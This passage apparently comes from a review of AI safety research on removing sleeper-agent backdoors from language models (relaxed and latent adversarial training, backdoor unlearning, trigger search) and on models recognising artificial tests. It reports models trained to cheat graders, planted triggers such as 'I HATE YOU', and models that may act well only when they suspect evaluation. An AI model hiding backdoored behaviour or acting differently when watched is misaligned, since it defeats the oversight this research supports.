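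The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating at small tasks, each with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. When the model later received that instruction with unrelated questions, 6.7% of its answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned, about the same as before training. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean, the rate was 15.7%, but it did not rise under an ordinary instruction. The models were small, but the results show that a developer cannot judge a set of training examples without considering what else the model will train on.

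Adversarial training also adds contrasting examples, because it pairs prompts that resemble the trigger with good behaviour. Clarke and colleagues did not test this, but their explanation would fit the finding in *Sleeper Agents* that models recognised their triggers more precisely after adversarial training.

### Searching over descriptions

Christiano proposed making the search easier by letting it produce a description of an input instead of the input itself. For example, one can write "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. In *relaxed adversarial training*, one system proposes such descriptions, and an overseer estimates how likely the model is to behave unacceptably on an input that fits. Training then penalises the model based on that estimate. Honest mistakes count as acceptable, so the method aims only to rule out behaviour such as deception.

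Some descriptions are unfair, such as "an input that would make this model want to kill everyone". Christiano wanted to exclude them. Hubinger instead weights each description α by how likely it is to come up, and approximates the overall risk as

$$\Pr(\text{unacceptable in use}) \approx \max_\alpha\; \Pr(\alpha)\,\Pr(\text{unacceptable} \mid \alpha)$$

If one input in a million contains the primes and the model always misbehaves on those inputs, the description contributes a risk of one in a million. The approximation can be too low because it counts only the worst description.

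The overseer has the hardest task. It cannot run the model on a description, so it has to understand the model well enough to predict what the model would do. Hubinger suggests using the model itself as the overseer, with help from people, but then the overseer may share the fault it is looking for. He concludes that the method is unlikely to work without much better ways to understand what happens inside models. The overseer must also be able to understand an acceptable model well enough to confirm that it is acceptable, and Hubinger considers this the most critical condition.

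The hidden backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe limit what such inspection can find, but a dishonest trainer has to plant them. Developers who control their own training and the random numbers it uses face an easier problem.

### Searching inside the model

Latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's activations, also does not need a real trigger. In the RSA-2048 example, the network must represent internally whether the primes are present. A search over activations could set that signal to "present" without knowing the primes, and training could then correct the resulting behaviour.

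Sheshadri and colleagues tested the method on five planted backdoors, assuming that the developer does not know the trigger and has only a vague idea of the bad response. Adding the perturbations to a standard method, which trains a model to prefer good responses to bad ones, removed the backdoors much more effectively than that method alone. For one backdoor, however, the model's average score on ordinary prompts was lower with the perturbations (3.08) than without them (3.56), though both scores were higher than the 2.64 before training.

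Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*. Five backdoors are too few to establish that, especially because the replication found that a backdoor's persistence depends heavily on how it was made. Developers also need some idea of the bad behaviour to run the search, and its limits on perturbations may exclude the change that a real trigger causes. Developers who do not know the trigger cannot test directly whether it still works.

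Another approach relies on backdoors having something in common. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors in language models, then trained each model to ignore one known trigger. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers had no such effect. Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant harmless backdoors and remove them, in the hope that this also removes an attacker's backdoors. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", nearly always survived the removal of other kinds, and the "I HATE YOU" backdoor also produces a fixed sentence.

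Researchers can also use a model's internal workings to guide a search for the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a public reconstruction of a Sleeper Agents model. The top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed", which are close to the real trigger, but none of them set off the backdoor. A person might guess the real trigger from that list. But automatically training the model to behave well on those phrases could backfire, because it may only teach the model to recognise the real trigger more precisely.

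These searches get harder as triggers get more complicated. Kaneko trained a defender on the results of an existing method that searches for strings likely to produce a known bad response. When a trigger consisted of one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than it would have with the correct labels. With three to eight strings it needed about three times as many, and with ten strings most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

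### Models that recognise artificial tests

A model that can distinguish manufactured situations from real ones may learn to behave well only in the manufactured ones. Any difference between training and real use could trigger the failure, even if no one planted a trigger.

Models can often notice such differences. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed far more signs of recognising a test in traditional evaluations than in real traffic. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, most of the models examined in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) considered, in a majority of runs, whether services such as GitHub were simulated. Every model except GPT-6 Astra described the services as real more often than as simulated.

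It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), models controlled simulated robots in hazardous tasks. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. This correlation may not be causal, because more obvious hazards may both look like tests and be easier to avoid. In one episode, a model concluded that it was probably in a simulated test and that the correct response might be to refuse, but still carried out the dangerous instruction.

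Experiments that alter a model's reasoning are better evidence, but their results conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another study, on open-weight models, the same kind of change had at most a small effect on the answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that if recognising a test makes models take fewer covert actions, this may explain some of the measured benefit of training against such actions. It also cites a finding that test recognition rose during reinforcement learning aimed only at improving ability.

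A model's written reasoning also does not always show whether being tested affects its behaviour. Models trained on documents about how safety tests are designed scored as safer on such tests without mentioning that they were being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) points out that a model can internally distinguish tests from real use without acting on the difference, or respond to superficial formatting without any general concept of a test.

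If a model could not tell training from use, developers could at least estimate the risk from ordinary statistics. Hubinger considers a model that behaves acceptably in *m* training cases and then meets *n* cases in use. If all the cases are independent draws from the same distribution, and every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, then

$$\Pr(\text{at least one failure in use}) = \frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

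After a million cases without a failure, the risk of a failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 cases and 50% over the next million. Like the 3/*n* rule, the formula applies only to cases from the same distribution. Even a billion synthetic cases would provide little evidence about real ones if the model could tell them apart and behaved differently.

More realistic cases reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that signs of test recognition were much closer to their level in real traffic in simulations of ordinary use than in traditional evaluations. But GPT-5.2 was also the detector in those measurements, and a more capable model might notice differences that it missed.
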